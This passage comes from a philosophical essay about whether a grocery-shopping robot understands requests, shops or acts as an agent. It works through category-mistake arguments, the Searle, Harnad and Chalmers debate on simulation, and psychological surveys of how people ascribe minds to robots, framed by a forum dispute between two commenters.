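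Noam Chomsky proposed in 1965 that category mistakes are grammatical errors. Words carry features such as "animate", and a verb like "admire" needs an animate subject, so "Sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule of grammar. If "shop" and "understand" also need animate subjects, "The robot is shopping" and "The robot understands" are ungrammatical. One objection is that the grammar would need very specific features. Hebrew has one verb for picking grapes and another for putting on socks, and it is a category mistake to use them for dates and gloves, so the grammar would need features for grapes and socks. Another objection is that a sentence can't become ungrammatical because of what it turns out to be about. "The customer by the fruit is shopping" is grammatical even if the customer turns out to be a robot.

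The most popular view is that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. If so, InPitzotl's claim that the robot understands is meaningless rather than false. But the negation of a category mistake is also meaningless. "The number two isn't blue" sounds as odd as "The number two is blue". That makes "The robot doesn't understand" meaningless as well, and Daemon spent much of the thread saying it. Daemon could refuse to say either sentence, but would then have to give up the argument that the robot fails to understand *because* it has no experience.

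Other philosophers think that category mistakes have a meaning but are neither true nor false. Daemon and InPitzotl would then both be failing to say anything true. Timothy Williamson has an argument against this view. Let *p* be the claim that the robot understands, and take two principles that seem hard to deny:

- *p* is true if and only if the robot understands.
- *p* is false if and only if the robot doesn't understand.

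If *p* isn't true, the first principle implies that the robot doesn't understand. If *p* isn't false, the second implies that it is not the case that the robot doesn't understand. These conclusions contradict each other. But some philosophers already give up the principles because of paradoxes such as "This sentence is false", so the argument isn't decisive.

Being too obviously false to be worth saying doesn't seem to explain why category mistakes sound wrong, since "2 + 2 = 5" is also obviously false and doesn't sound wrong in the same way. And the claim that the robot understands isn't obviously false, since people could dispute it for 214 comments.

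Magidor is one of the main defenders of another account, based on presupposition. Both "George stopped smoking" and "George hasn't stopped smoking" presuppose that George used to smoke. Similarly, both "Two is green" and "Two isn't green" presuppose that the number two has a colour. This explains why the negation sounds as bad as the original, and why "If numbers have colours, then two is green" sounds much better.

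"The robot is shopping" might presuppose that robots can have aims, and "The robot understands" that they can grasp things or fail to. But if robots can't have aims, "This robot isn't shopping, it's restocking the shelves" should sound as odd as "Two isn't green", and to most people it probably doesn't.

On one version of the account, whether a sentence sounds odd depends on what the speakers assume. Magidor's example is "The priest is pregnant", which sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men and normal to people who know that some churches ordain women. So if "The robot is shopping" sounds wrong to Daemon and fine to InPitzotl, they assume different things about robots, and we still have to find out who is right.

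### Only living things

Wittgenstein seems to offer a reason for Daemon's assumption. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he remarks that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it sees or is blind, hears or is deaf, is conscious or unconscious. A stone can't see, but it isn't blind, because only something that might have seen can be blind. Likewise, a defender of the category-mistake charge can say that a robot that brings leeks by mistake has malfunctioned, like a toaster that burns the bread, rather than misunderstood anyone.

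This is the most persuasive form of the charge, because it explains how Daemon could refuse both descriptions. Yet the words "behaves like" could apply to some machines. Wittgenstein also says that we speak of dolls and spirits as thinking. A grocery robot behaves like a person in some ways and not in others, and Wittgenstein gives no rule for how much resemblance is enough.

Paul Ziff left no such room in "The Feelings of Robots" (1959). Douglas Long explains in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) that Ziff was making a claim about language. The words "feels tired" go only with expressions for living creatures, and a robot is a mechanism, so "The robot feels tired" is a contradiction if we mean it literally. Ziff wrote of robots, "Perhaps they will take things but they will not literally borrow them." They might also voice apologies without making any, and calculate without reasoning.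 A follower of Ziff would say that the grocery robot takes bananas and transmits a payment but doesn't shop. Ziff's argument doesn't depend on any particular technology, as Okamoto observes in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate* (2018), so better engineering can't refute it.

Borrowing is a well-chosen example because the borrower has to owe the object back, not just move it. Buying also takes more than moving an object. The law would normally treat the robot's owner as the buyer of the bananas, because a robot can't own anything or be a party to a contract. But this restriction has little to do with understanding, since young children can't make most contracts either, and they understand requests for bananas.

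Ziff also argued that a robot's behaviour depends on the whim of its maker, who could have it act tired after lifting a feather or cry out when someone strokes it. A programmer could equally have the grocery robot fetch leeks whenever it heard "bananas". Putnam answered this kind of argument by saying that surgeons might one day be able to alter a person's responses too. If the patient could still learn and change afterwards, we wouldn't say they had no mind. He added that it just happens to be true that nobody designed us. If we discovered that somebody had designed us and foreseen every word we say, we wouldn't conclude that we had never been conscious.

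Ziff gave a different argument in conversation with Putnam. Suppose something in the garden looks and grows like a flower, but turns out to contain gears, wheels and tiny furnaces. We would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff inferred that structure, not behaviour, decides whether a thing is alive, and that a thing that isn't alive can't be conscious. Putnam replied that plants hardly behave at all, so we naturally judge them by their structure. The way behaviour is organised should count for much more in something that acts like a person. He also pointed out that we can imagine a robot that hates people or falls in love, absurd as that may be, but we can't imagine a married bachelor. So the claim that a robot is alive may be false, but it isn't a contradiction.

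Long accepts Ziff's conclusion and gives a better reason for it. The behaviour of people and animals expresses needs and interests that they develop naturally, and these let us understand what they are doing. Any purpose that a robot's behaviour serves is its designer's. Long takes part of this argument from the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, although Rosenberg thought that a machine could in principle be rational and called the opposite view "protoplasmic chauvinism". Rosenberg held that whether something counts as a given kind of performance depends partly on its point. We doubt that the horse Clever Hans could count because we can't see what a horse would do with arithmetic, whereas chimpanzees that learned sign language used it to ask for tickling, car rides and bananas.

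A chimpanzee that signs for a banana wants to eat it, whereas the robot doesn't eat. But a man who hates bananas can buy them for his daughter, so a shopper needn't have any interest in the fruit itself. Long could say that the man is interested in pleasing his daughter, and that the robot isn't interested in anything. Toyota's robots may well have no interests, but that is a factual claim, which further evidence could support or undermine, and Rosenberg thought that a later machine might have interests of its own. Good factual reasons for denying that robots understand make "the robot understands" look like a false statement rather than a category mistake.

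### Parts and wholes

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker built a well-known argument on Wittgenstein's remark. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) they complain that scientists write as if the brain believes, interprets or decides. People and other animals need brains to do these things, but it doesn't follow that their brains do them. Joe can frown at an unclear request, ask someone to repeat it, and point to the bananas he thinks she means. His brain can't do any of that, so it doesn't behave like a human being in the way Wittgenstein required. Bennett and Hacker call this error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

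Their argument doesn't apply to a whole robot. It would count against saying that the robot's network recognised the bananas or that its processor understood the request, but it is the whole robot that turns towards the shelf, reaches out and brings the fruit home. If anything, the argument weakens Searle's case against the robot, because the man he puts inside it is a part, and a part is the wrong place to look for understanding. Hacker has argued separately that machines don't think. To show that a whole robot doesn't understand, he needs a further premise about what thinking things must be like, which the argument about parts and wholes doesn't supply.

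Even the argument about brains is controversial. Dennett replied that scientists can usefully ascribe simpler, partial versions of belief or decision to parts of the brain, as long as they don't credit any part with the full abilities of the person. If he is right, it isn't a mistake to say that the robot's network recognises bananas in a limited way.

### Five red apples

Near the beginning of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines sending someone shopping with a slip marked "five red apples", who gives it to the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", then looks up "red" in a table and finds a colour sample beside it. He counts to five, and at each number takes out an apple that matches the sample.

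Wittgenstein imagines someone asking how the shopkeeper knows what to do with the word "five". He answers that he assumes the shopkeeper acts as described, and that explanations come to an end somewhere. When the questioner asks what "five" means, Wittgenstein replies that only the word's use was in question, not its meaning. Later in the book he compares understanding to being able to do something, and denies that it is a mental process that accompanies the words.

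Wittgenstein's shopkeeper works rather like Toyota's robot, which goes to the place stored for a product and compares what it sees there with a database. If he understands the slip because he uses it correctly, it is hard to say why the robot doesn't understand its list. Nothing in the story depends on what he feels. The story is therefore one of InPitzotl's best examples, although Wittgenstein's remark about living human beings gave Daemon the best form of the charge.

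Wittgenstein doesn't say that matching colours to a chart is all there is to understanding "red". No real shopkeeper looks the word up, and some interpreters think he made his shopkeeper absurdly mechanical on purpose. The words on the slip also belong to a wider practice in which people haggle, send back bruised fruit and tell each other when they have brought the wrong thing. The shopkeeper presumably takes part in all this, but Toyota's robot doesn't. The messenger could carry the slip to the shop and the apples home without being able to read, and a robot might do no more than that.

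### Who decides what the word covers

In calling the robot's shopping a category error, Daemon assumes the restriction that needs proving, as InPitzotl pointed out by comparing it with the theory that only girls can shop. Some restrictions can be justified. A number can't be asleep, because sleeping is something a body does over time and a number has no body. Nobody can give a similar explanation for "only girls can shop". Daemon therefore has to explain why a robot can't understand, and the explanation given is that understanding requires experience, which the robot lacks. That may be right, but Daemon had already made that argument, and calling the shopping a category error doesn't strengthen it.

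In 1950 Turing predicted that usage would change, and that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People did come to talk this way, but Daemon showed 21 years after the century ended that they could still be contradicted.

Even if everyone came to agree with Turing, we would have to know why. Sailors stopped calling whales fish because they learned something about whales. The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations, and it now means a machine because people found a new use for the word, not because they discovered something about what it already described. InPitzotl needs the first kind of change, in which people notice that machines now do what "understand" already meant.

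Putnam argued that there may be no fact to discover about whether a robot is conscious. He imagined robots that obey the same psychological laws as people and build robots of their own, which he called ROBOTS. A robot philosopher wonders whether ROBOTS have sensations, and decides that nobody can ever know. Putnam thinks this is confused, because the philosopher already has the full physical and psychological description of the ROBOTS and there is no further fact to learn. He says we are in the same position with robots. Whether they are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", and until we decide whether to treat them as fellow members of our linguistic community, the claim that they are conscious has no truth value. He would prefer to include them, since discriminating by the hardness of someone's body parts seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

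Rogers Albritton, commenting on Putnam's paper, thought Putnam was "too ready to give robots the vote". He quoted Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude towards another human being is an attitude towards a soul, not an opinion that the person has one. Albritton didn't doubt that we might helplessly accept a talking robot into our linguistic community, but he thought that Putnam, in imagining a robot with the same psychology as ours, took for granted a good deal about us that isn't obviously true.

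Putnam's view is also less plausible for understanding than for consciousness. We could decide to treat the grocery robot as a member of the household, but it would still fail to notice when a banana falls on the way to the basket. Our decision wouldn't determine whether it can take in a new request or recognise its own mistake, and these abilities are a large part of what most people mean by understanding.

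### What people say about robots

If Ziff was right about the rules of English, ordinary speakers should be reluctant to say that robots see, remember or plan. Psychologists and philosophers have tested this.

Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, told people stories about Jimmy, who was a simple robot in some versions and an ordinary undergraduate in others. In one story, Jimmy is in a room with a red, a blue and a green box, and when told to put the red box in front of the door, he does so without difficulty. Participants rated whether Jimmy saw red on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). In another story, Jimmy gets an electric shock from the box, and participants rated whether he felt pain. People without philosophical training tended to say that the robot saw red but not that it felt pain, while philosophers tended to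 deny both.

In a later experiment, participants were more willing to say that the robot smelled isoamyl acetate than that it smelled vomit or bananas. Isoamyl acetate smells of bananas, but few participants would have recognised the name. Sytsma and Machery think ordinary people separate states that feel good or bad from states that don't, rather than conscious states from unconscious ones. If so, many people share Daemon's intuition about pain but don't extend it to everything we perceive.

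Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman (2017) asked American adults to what extent a robot or a beetle had each of forty mental capacities. People were fairly willing to say the robot could remember things, recognise others and communicate, but much less willing to say it could be hungry or proud. Weisman (2022) reviews the wider research in *Extraordinary entities* and finds a similar pattern. Nearly everyone except very young children agrees that robots aren't alive, yet people of all ages are comfortable treating them as agents that plan, remember and reason. The results are more mixed on whether people think robots have emotions or see them as social partners.

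This counts against Ziff, because if English allowed psychological words only for living things, most English speakers would be breaking the rule without noticing. Weisman also denies that robots are the only exception to an otherwise clear division between animate and inanimate things. Plants, germs and spirits have always been hard to classify, and children in particular have trouble with plants.

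How people talk about machines also seems to depend on how familiar they are with them. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported a survey of 300 American adults, 67% of whom gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious. People who used it more often tended to give it a higher chance. They may have noticed something, or its fluency may have charmed them.

The studies are limited as evidence about grocery robots. Seeing red isn't understanding a request, and a participant who reads that Jimmy did as he was told may just go along with the story. Daemon can also say that the participants were speaking loosely, as people do when they say that a printer hates them. But a metaphor should extend easily to other words of the same kind, and these participants were selective. Someone who says that the robot saw the red box but didn't feel the shock seems to be distinguishing two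 claims rather than speaking loosely.

Surveys can show that people find sentences like "the robot understands" intelligible, and roughly when they apply them, but not that the sentences are true. Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll. Even if a large majority said the robot understood what it was doing, that wouldn't show that it understood anything. It would, however, be good evidence against the claim that English doesn't allow such sentences.

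### Whether the dispute is only about a word

On 12 October, the day before the category charge, Daemon told InPitzotl that he could redefine "understanding" so that a robot could do it, but that the kind of understanding Daemon meant would still exist. InPitzotl replied that Daemon was the one redefining the word. If they merely use the word differently, they are like two people arguing over whether submarines swim. English speakers say that submarines don't, while Russian has a verb that covers both swimmers and ships, but we learn nothing about submarines from that difference.

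David Chalmers suggests testing disputes like this by forbidding the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree about anything. If we forbid "shopping", Daemon and InPitzotl have very little left to disagree about, because they agree that the robot goes to the shop, takes the fruit, pays and comes back. That part of the dispute therefore looks verbal.

Much of their disagreement isn't about definitions and would remain if they stopped using the word "understanding". They made opposing predictions about whether computers would go on misreading sentences about councillors and protestors, and InPitzotl was right. They could also still disagree about whether anything in the robot is about bananas in its own right or only because people interpret it that way, and about whether a lack of feeling would ever show in the robot's behavior.

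Some researchers in artificial intelligence have suggested using a separate label for each sense of "understands". "Understands/h" means what humans do, with everything that human experience brings to it, and "understands/r" means what a suitable robot does. Daemon's claim that the robot doesn't understand/h the request and InPitzotl's claim that it understands/r the request can then both be right.

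"Understand" doesn't behave like a word with separate senses for people and robots. Ryle liked a joke from Dickens about a lady who went home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair, which works because "in" has to mean two things at once. "Joe and the robot both understood the request" may be false, but it doesn't sound like that kind of joke. Using separate labels for human and robot understanding also wouldn't settle the main disagreement, which is whether experience is part of human understanding or only accompanies it. And if every difference in experience created a new sense, blind and sighted people would need separate labels whenever they talked about ripe fruit.

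One can also define a word so that it requires feeling. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) allows this for the phrase "means what it says", but points out that we would still act on the words of a robot like C-3PO from *Star Wars* if its reports were reliable and it did what it said it would do. We would be much worse off if we ignored it. Similarly, the owner of a reliable grocery robot would act on its report that the shop has run out of bananas, whichever definition she prefers.

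The choice of word can still do harm. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, ask anyone who uses "thinking" in a special technical sense to say so, because the ordinary sense has moral consequences. They believe that selling a robot with near-human intelligence would be slavery. They also believe that no existing robot has any mental abilities, but they leave open whether one ever could. They therefore agree with Daemon about today's machines without accusing anyone of a category mistake.

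If we are told that Joe understood a request, we also expect him to choose something sensible when the bananas have run out, to ask if he isn't sure how many to buy, and to know afterwards whether he did what we wanted. People usually have all of these abilities together, but a robot may have only some of them. Its owner therefore needs to know which ones it has before she relies on a claim that it understood her.

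## Whether simulated understanding is understanding

Daemon also said that the robot simulates shopping. This objection is more modest than the charge of a category error, because someone who makes it can admit that the robot closely resembles a shopper and deny only that the resemblance is enough.

Searle had argued the same way about understanding in 1980. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench the programmers. He thought understanding was as biological as lactation, and a simulation of lactation produces no milk. In his view, people who expect understanding from a program confuse simulating a thing with duplicating it.

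### Fires, storms and sums

Searle's examples are counterexamples to a pattern of inference:

1. *x* simulates *y*.
2. *y* has the property *P*.
3. So *x* has the property *P*.

If *y* is a fire and *P* is the property of burning things, the first two lines are true and the third is false. So simulating something that understands doesn't guarantee understanding. But a bad inference can still have a true conclusion, and the fire example doesn't show that simulations *never* have the property in question. To show that, Searle needs understanding to be like burning in the relevant way.

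Jack Copeland, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agrees that the inference is invalid but accuses Searle of making it in reverse. If a man simulates a neural network by hand without understanding Chinese, it doesn't follow that the network doesn't understand Chinese, just as we don't conclude that fires are cool because a model of one is cool to the touch.

Sometimes a simulation produces the real thing. In *The Mind's I*, a 1981 anthology he published with Douglas Hofstadter, Dennett imagined a computer simulation of a mathematician. If it worked well, we would accept its proofs, because a good enough representation of a proof is a proof. He thought the same was true of songs, but not of milk. He asked whether the mind's product is more like a song or like milk, and observed that it looks abstract, like a song, if we think of it as control of the body.

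Chess is similar. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for playing it, a list of instructions that a person could follow without knowing the game, or even that it was a game. Someone playing against this person is in a real game and can lose it, though we can argue about whether the person is playing chess, or the person together with the instructions, or neither.

Hofstadter's contribution to the book includes a conversation among three students. One makes Searle's point about a simulated hurricane, and another answers that we should look for its effects on the simulated coast and not expect to get wet ourselves. This is fair, but the simulation still produces no rain outside the computer. The proof is different because it is as useful outside the computer as inside.

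Daemon wouldn't have accepted the proof either. When TheMadFool mentioned programs that prove theorems, Daemon replied that the programs "aren't doing things, we are using them to do things", just as an abacus doesn't prove that 1 + 1 = 2 when someone pushes two beads together. TheMadFool asked whether, by the same reasoning, a teacher who asks a class of six-year-olds to add 1 + 1 is the only one doing anything. People who hold what Searle called weak AI go as far as Daemon does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think even a computer's calculation is only "as-if calculation".

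The abacus is a poor comparison for a theorem prover, because an abacus user moves every bead and has to know when to stop. A theorem prover can find a proof that its user didn't know and couldn't have found. Daemon could still insist that the user did the proving, as a person who digs a trench with an excavator does the digging. But the proof is still real, just as the trench is, so Daemon's reply is only about who deserves credit for it. Searle's simulated fire differs because it produces no result.

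In Anatoly Mickevich's 1961 Russian short story "The Game", 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours, each doing a small calculation. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of machine thinking isn't thinking. He may be right, but the students still produced a translation that anyone who reads Russian could use. So the product of a process can be real even if nobody taking part understands it. This helps answer whether the robot shops, but helps much less with whether it understands what it is doing.

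### Diamonds, hearts and hurricanes

A rule for telling the two kinds of case apart would settle the matter if it showed which kind understanding belongs to. Haugeland offered a simple one in 1985. He remarked that artificial intelligence might be better named "synthetic intelligence", because jewellers call fake diamonds "artificial" and genuine diamonds made in a factory "synthetic". A synthetic diamond is a diamond because it has a diamond's structure, regardless of its origin, while sparkling glass is only an imitation.

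Haugeland's rule works for diamonds because we know what a diamond is. Chemists established only in the 1790s that it is a form of carbon. A jeweller in 1700 could have tested the hardness and sparkle of a stone from a modern factory, but he couldn't have said whether these properties made it a diamond or just usually accompanied being one. We likewise can't say which properties make something count as understanding. InPitzotl thinks the robot has the structure that matters, which is a goal, a picture of its surroundings and a way of correcting mistakes. Daemon thinks it has only the outward signs that usually accompany understanding. Both can accept the rule without changing their minds.

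James Moor's 1988 term "pseudorealization fallacy" is a useful name for the error Searle had in mind, which is treating a mere model of a process as a realisation of it. Moor thought Searle's argument was right about a mistaken conception of artificial intelligence and wrong about a better one. That seems a sensible division, but to say that the robot merely models understanding, we would have to know what a realisation of understanding requires.

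Harnad's rule is that a model becomes the real thing only if it has the causal properties that matter. A synthetic heart has them because it pumps blood, whereas a computer model of a heart pumps nothing, however accurate it is. *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (Harnad, 2012) makes the same point with the equation *x*² + *y*² = *r*², which captures the structure of a circle exactly but isn't round. A computer model of the solar system captures how gravity moves the planets, but nothing in the computer orbits anything. The computer's own causes and effects are those of a machine executing a program.

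Harnad also argues that we make this mistake about minds but never about planets because thinking is invisible to everyone except the thinker. Anyone can see that nothing is moving in the planetary model, if necessary by taking off the virtual-reality goggles, but an observer can't check in the same way whether a program that behaves as though it were thinking really is.

This is probably true as psychology, but it weakens the comparison with fire. We know that a simulated furnace doesn't heat the house because we can read a thermometer, but we have no instrument that measures understanding. If understanding is invisible from outside, we can't observe whether a simulation has it, and the comparison shows only what would be true if understanding were like heat.

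David Chalmers has the most precise rule. Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, starts from a system's causal organisation, meaning the pattern in which its parts affect one another, whatever the parts consist of. Write T(*x*) for the causal organisation of *x*. A property *P* is what he calls an organisational invariant if any two systems with the same organisation are alike in having it or lacking it:

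∀*x* ∀*y* (T(*x*) = T(*y*) → (*P*(*x*) ↔ *P*(*y*)))

Most properties depend on more than causal organisation. An aeroplane moved to the ground keeps its causal organisation but is no longer flying. If we replaced a stomach bit by bit with metal parts that affected each other in the same pattern, it would at some point stop breaking down food. A hurricane must contain wind and air, so a computer model with the same organisation is not a hurricane. But some properties, called organisational invariants, depend only on causal organisation, so a good enough simulation of a system with such a property has the property too. Chalmers thinks that most mental properties are organisational invariants.

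Chalmers's argument has two parts. Some mental properties, such as believing and learning, are in his view defined by their causal role, so anything with the right organisation has them. This is functionalism again, and someone who isn't a functionalist will reject the definition. Conscious experience is harder, since a feeling doesn't seem to be defined by its causal role. To address it, Chalmers extends the familiar thought experiment in which silicon parts gradually replace a person's neurons. Suppose that replacing one neural circuit with silicon changed what the person experienced, perhaps from bright red to bright blue. Then we could install the silicon circuit beside the neural one and switch back and forth between them. The person's experience would alternate between red and blue, but everything else in the brain would carry on exactly as before, so the person could never notice the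 change, remark on it or wonder what had happened. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the replacement wouldn't change the experience.

Harnad replies that the person's silence is no evidence, since Chalmers has stipulated that the switch makes no difference to behaviour. A system that lost all feeling when the switch flipped would still report that it felt fine. In Harnad's phrase, "you get out of a premise what you put into it". He is right about the reports, but Chalmers's case doesn't rest on them alone. It would be very strange if my whole visual world turned blue and I didn't notice, even privately. Harnad answers that noticing is itself something we feel, and that Chalmers assumes otherwise when he defines it by what it does. By this stage they are arguing about whether noticing is a role or a feeling, which is an older dispute than the one about simulation.

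Chalmers's rule gives a clear answer about understanding only if we already know whether understanding is a matter of organisation, feeling or chemistry. The same is true of the jewellers' rule and Harnad's rule.

Chalmers's rule implies that a system with the same fine-grained organisation as Joe's brain would understand what Joe understands, apart from whatever depends on his surroundings. Toyota's robot has no such organisation. Its engineers built it to get products off shelves, not to copy or model a shopper's brain. So the robot isn't a simulation of understanding in the sense that meteorologists simulate storms. If it does understand what it is doing, Chalmers's argument doesn't show it.

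"Simulate" can also mean "pretend". In the forum thread, Tom Storm described people in government and management who can talk for an hour in ready-made phrases without knowing what they are saying. Someone who simulates understanding in this sense doesn't understand, because otherwise it wouldn't be pretence. When people say that a robot merely simulates understanding, some of their confidence may come from this sense of the word. But it doesn't fit Toyota's robot, which isn't trying to convince anyone that it knows about bananas.

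### The act, the control and the mental state

Whether the robot understands its errand is easier to judge if we ask separately whether its actions in the shop, the process that controls it, and any state of mind it may have are simulated.

The outward act is real, not simulated, since InPitzotl's robot moves real fruit and real money changes hands. An actor who puts wax bananas in a basket and hands over stage money is simulating shopping. A mystery shopper, whom a supermarket chain pays to pose as an ordinary customer, really buys the bananas. The difference lies in what happens to the fruit and the money, and by that test the robot is like the mystery shopper. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises similar doubts about walking, which animals normally do with their limbs. We don't say that a woman with artificial legs simulates walking to the shop.

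Daemon could reply that shopping requires a shopper with a purpose. If so, the robot may not be shopping, but calling its actions a simulation would wrongly suggest that it hasn't taken the fruit off the shelf.

The control isn't simulated either, at least in the ordinary sense. When the program compares the robot's position with the map and turns the wheels, it really steers the robot. Controlling something is more like adding than like burning, because it means producing the right outputs from the inputs, and it doesn't matter much what produces them.

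But a control program also needs something to control, and Harnad insists that sensing and moving are no more computation than flying is. A robot needs a camera that detects real light and an arm that pushes real objects, and no program can be either. Harnad (1994), in *Artificial Life*, uses the same idea to distinguish synthetic creatures from virtual ones. A synthetic creature could be made of radically different materials from us and still be alive, as long as it interacted with the real world in the relevant ways. A virtual creature is a set of symbols that we can interpret as being alive. A grocery robot that finds and lifts bananas isn't virtual, so the machine as a whole is closer to the synthetic heart than to Searle's fire. The only open question is whether what it really does amounts to understanding. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad writes that a language model which was also an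 autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", provided it came near his demanding standard for grounding.

A sceptic might grant that the robot's cameras and arms are real but hold that the program between them only simulates a mind. Toyota's robots do seem to divide this way. Harnad considers such a division for a robot that met his standard, and doubts that it would work. He suspects that sensing and moving are most of what a brain does throughout, so that separating out a purely computational core would be like trying to run a heart as a program with a tube at either end. He calls this an empirical question. The supermarket trials suggest that the division works tolerably well for one errand on a quiet night, but they don't show that it would work for everything a person does in a lifetime.

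The simulation argument still has some force when applied to the robot's mental state. Someone can agree that the robot really steers and brings back real bananas, and still consistently say that it has only a working imitation of knowing what bananas are.

Evolution gives us a reason to be suspicious of the distinction between simulated and real understanding. Natural selection acts on what animals do. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if an animal that merely processed information could do as well in every situation as one that really understood, selection couldn't favour the one that understood, and it would be a puzzle why we understand. Searle's partial answer is that selection chooses only among the animals that exist. Perhaps brains do the job by understanding, and no animal ever evolved that did it by processing information alone. Similarly, birds have feathers even though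 there are other ways to fly. But if understanding is just one of several ways to do the job, it is less clear why a machine that does it another way lacks anything important.

### One policy in two shops

Engineers often run a robot's policy in software before they let it loose on real shelves, as Vakharia and colleagues did with their planner. Suppose a policy receives the request "Please get me some bananas" and a stream of camera images, and sends out commands to the wheels and arm. Call the request *g*, the image at step *t* *o*ₜ, and the command *a*ₜ. Then

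*a*ₜ = π(*g*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ),

where π is the policy, which for simplicity involves no randomness.

The same policy file controls the robot in both the simulated shop and the real one. In the simulation, a program stores the positions of the aisles, the fruit and the robot, calculates how each command would change them, and draws the image a camera would see. In the real shop, the result of each command depends on the physical floor, motors and bananas, and an actual camera provides the image.

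| | Software shop | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Shop and bananas | Simulated | Real |
| Images | Drawn by a program | From a camera |
| Policy's calculations | Real | Real |
| Movement and grip | Simulated | Real |
| Payment | Simulated | Real |
| Fruit in the kitchen | None | One bunch |

If the two streams of images matched exactly, the formula implies that the commands would also match at every step, and nothing in the policy would indicate which shop the robot was in.

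In practice the simulated and real streams soon diverge. Say the robot lifts a 1.2-kilogram bunch of bananas between two fingers, each pressing with 15 newtons. To hold the bunch, each finger must press with at least 1.2 × 9.81 / (2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and peel. If the programmers assumed that μ is 0.5, each finger needs about 11.8 newtons and the simulated bunch stays put. If the real peel is damp and μ is 0.3, each finger needs about 19.6 newtons and the real bunch slips. The policy sent the same command both times, but the result in simulation depended on the friction the programmers assumed, while the result in the shop depended on the actual peel.

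Payment is an odd case because, even in the real shop, it is a change in some computers' records, so a simulated payment and a real one can be nearly identical as computation. The real payment is real because a bank honours it. If an engineer accidentally connected the software shop to a live account, the account's owner would pay real money for simulated bananas. So whether something is simulated can depend on what it connects to rather than what it is made of.

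Searle would object to the third row of the table. In the 1990s he came to think that computation exists only relative to someone who interprets a physical process that way, and that on a generous enough interpretation the molecules in a wall are running a word processor. If he were right, it wouldn't be a plain fact that the policy runs in both shops. Chalmers answers that a system runs a program only if it would respond as the program specifies to every possible input, including those it never gets. A wall doesn't meet that condition, and neither does a recording of the robot's motor commands from a successful trip. If the robot played back the recording in a shop where everything happened exactly as before, it would bring home the bananas, but it wouldn't turn aside for an unexpected trolley. Like the wind-up doll, the recording would be a fairly good example of simulated control.

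Does the policy understand the request in one shop and not in the other? If Joe puts on goggles and looks for bananas in the software shop, the shopping is simulated, but he understands what he has been asked to do, just as a pilot in a flight simulator really knows how to land. Coming home without fruit doesn't show that he didn't understand. A person's understanding of a task isn't simulated just because the task is.

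The policy's position isn't quite like Joe's, because Joe still has eyes and hands when he wears the goggles, while the policy has neither when it runs in software. Harnad would count the software run as virtual, with no connection to anything outside the computer. Chalmers would say that whatever the policy itself contributes to understanding is the same in the simulation and the real shop, though he allows that some mental properties also depend on the surroundings. For example, nobody can know that there are bananas on the stand if there is no stand, so even a robot capable of knowledge would know this only in the real shop.

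InPitzotl has a harder choice than either of them. He argued that the robot understands because of the processes that let it succeed, and those processes also run in the software shop. If he says that the policy understands there too, he can use the real bananas only as evidence that it shops, not that it understands. If he says that it doesn't, he has to explain how a real banana adds understanding to a calculation that might have been the same without one. His best option seems to be Harnad's answer, that understanding belongs to the whole robot and not to the policy.

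Daemon would say that the policy understands nothing in either shop because it feels nothing in either. That view is consistent, but whether it is true doesn't depend on anyone having built the software shop.

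## Whether the robot is an agent

If understanding belongs to the whole robot and not just to its policy, the robot must be something that acts. Daemon denied that the robot acts, and thought that we merely use computers to do things. When InPitzotl described an agent as something that pursues goals, Daemon answered, "We have a goal, for the robot."

Daemon gave four reasons in the thread for denying that the robot is an agent: it isn't conscious, it doesn't want anything, it is one thing only because we choose to see it that way, and we wouldn't hold it responsible for what it did. Each reason needs its own answer because one can be true when another is false. For example, a dog is conscious but not legally responsible, and the reverse is true of a company.

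### Coffee and dancing

InPitzotl asked why shaking is something he does when he dances, but not when he has drunk too much coffee. He is conscious and feels himself shaking both times, so consciousness can't explain the difference. He is also conscious while his body gives off infrared radiation and exerts a very slight gravitational pull on Jupiter, and those aren't actions either.

Daemon replied that only conscious beings can act, though not everything they do is an action. This is consistent, and no example of a conscious person shaking can refute it, but it doesn't explain what an action is. When InPitzotl pressed the point, Daemon defined agency as an actor's capacity to act, in contrast to objects that react to natural forces through "unthinking deterministic processes". Defining agency as an actor's capacity to act is circular. Determinism doesn't help much either, since adding a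 random number generator would make the robot's program less predictable without making the robot any more of an agent. The definition therefore depends on the word "unthinking", and whether the robot thinks is part of what they were arguing about.

InPitzotl explained that when he dances, he has a goal, selects movements he expects to achieve it, tracks how they are going and adjusts them. None of this happens when coffee makes him shake, although he may notice that he is shaking. His explanation doesn't mention consciousness, but it doesn't show that an unconscious thing could do all this. Daemon could object that people do the selecting and adjusting consciously, but often they don't. A practised dancer corrects her balance many times a minute without noticing.

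### One hand against the other

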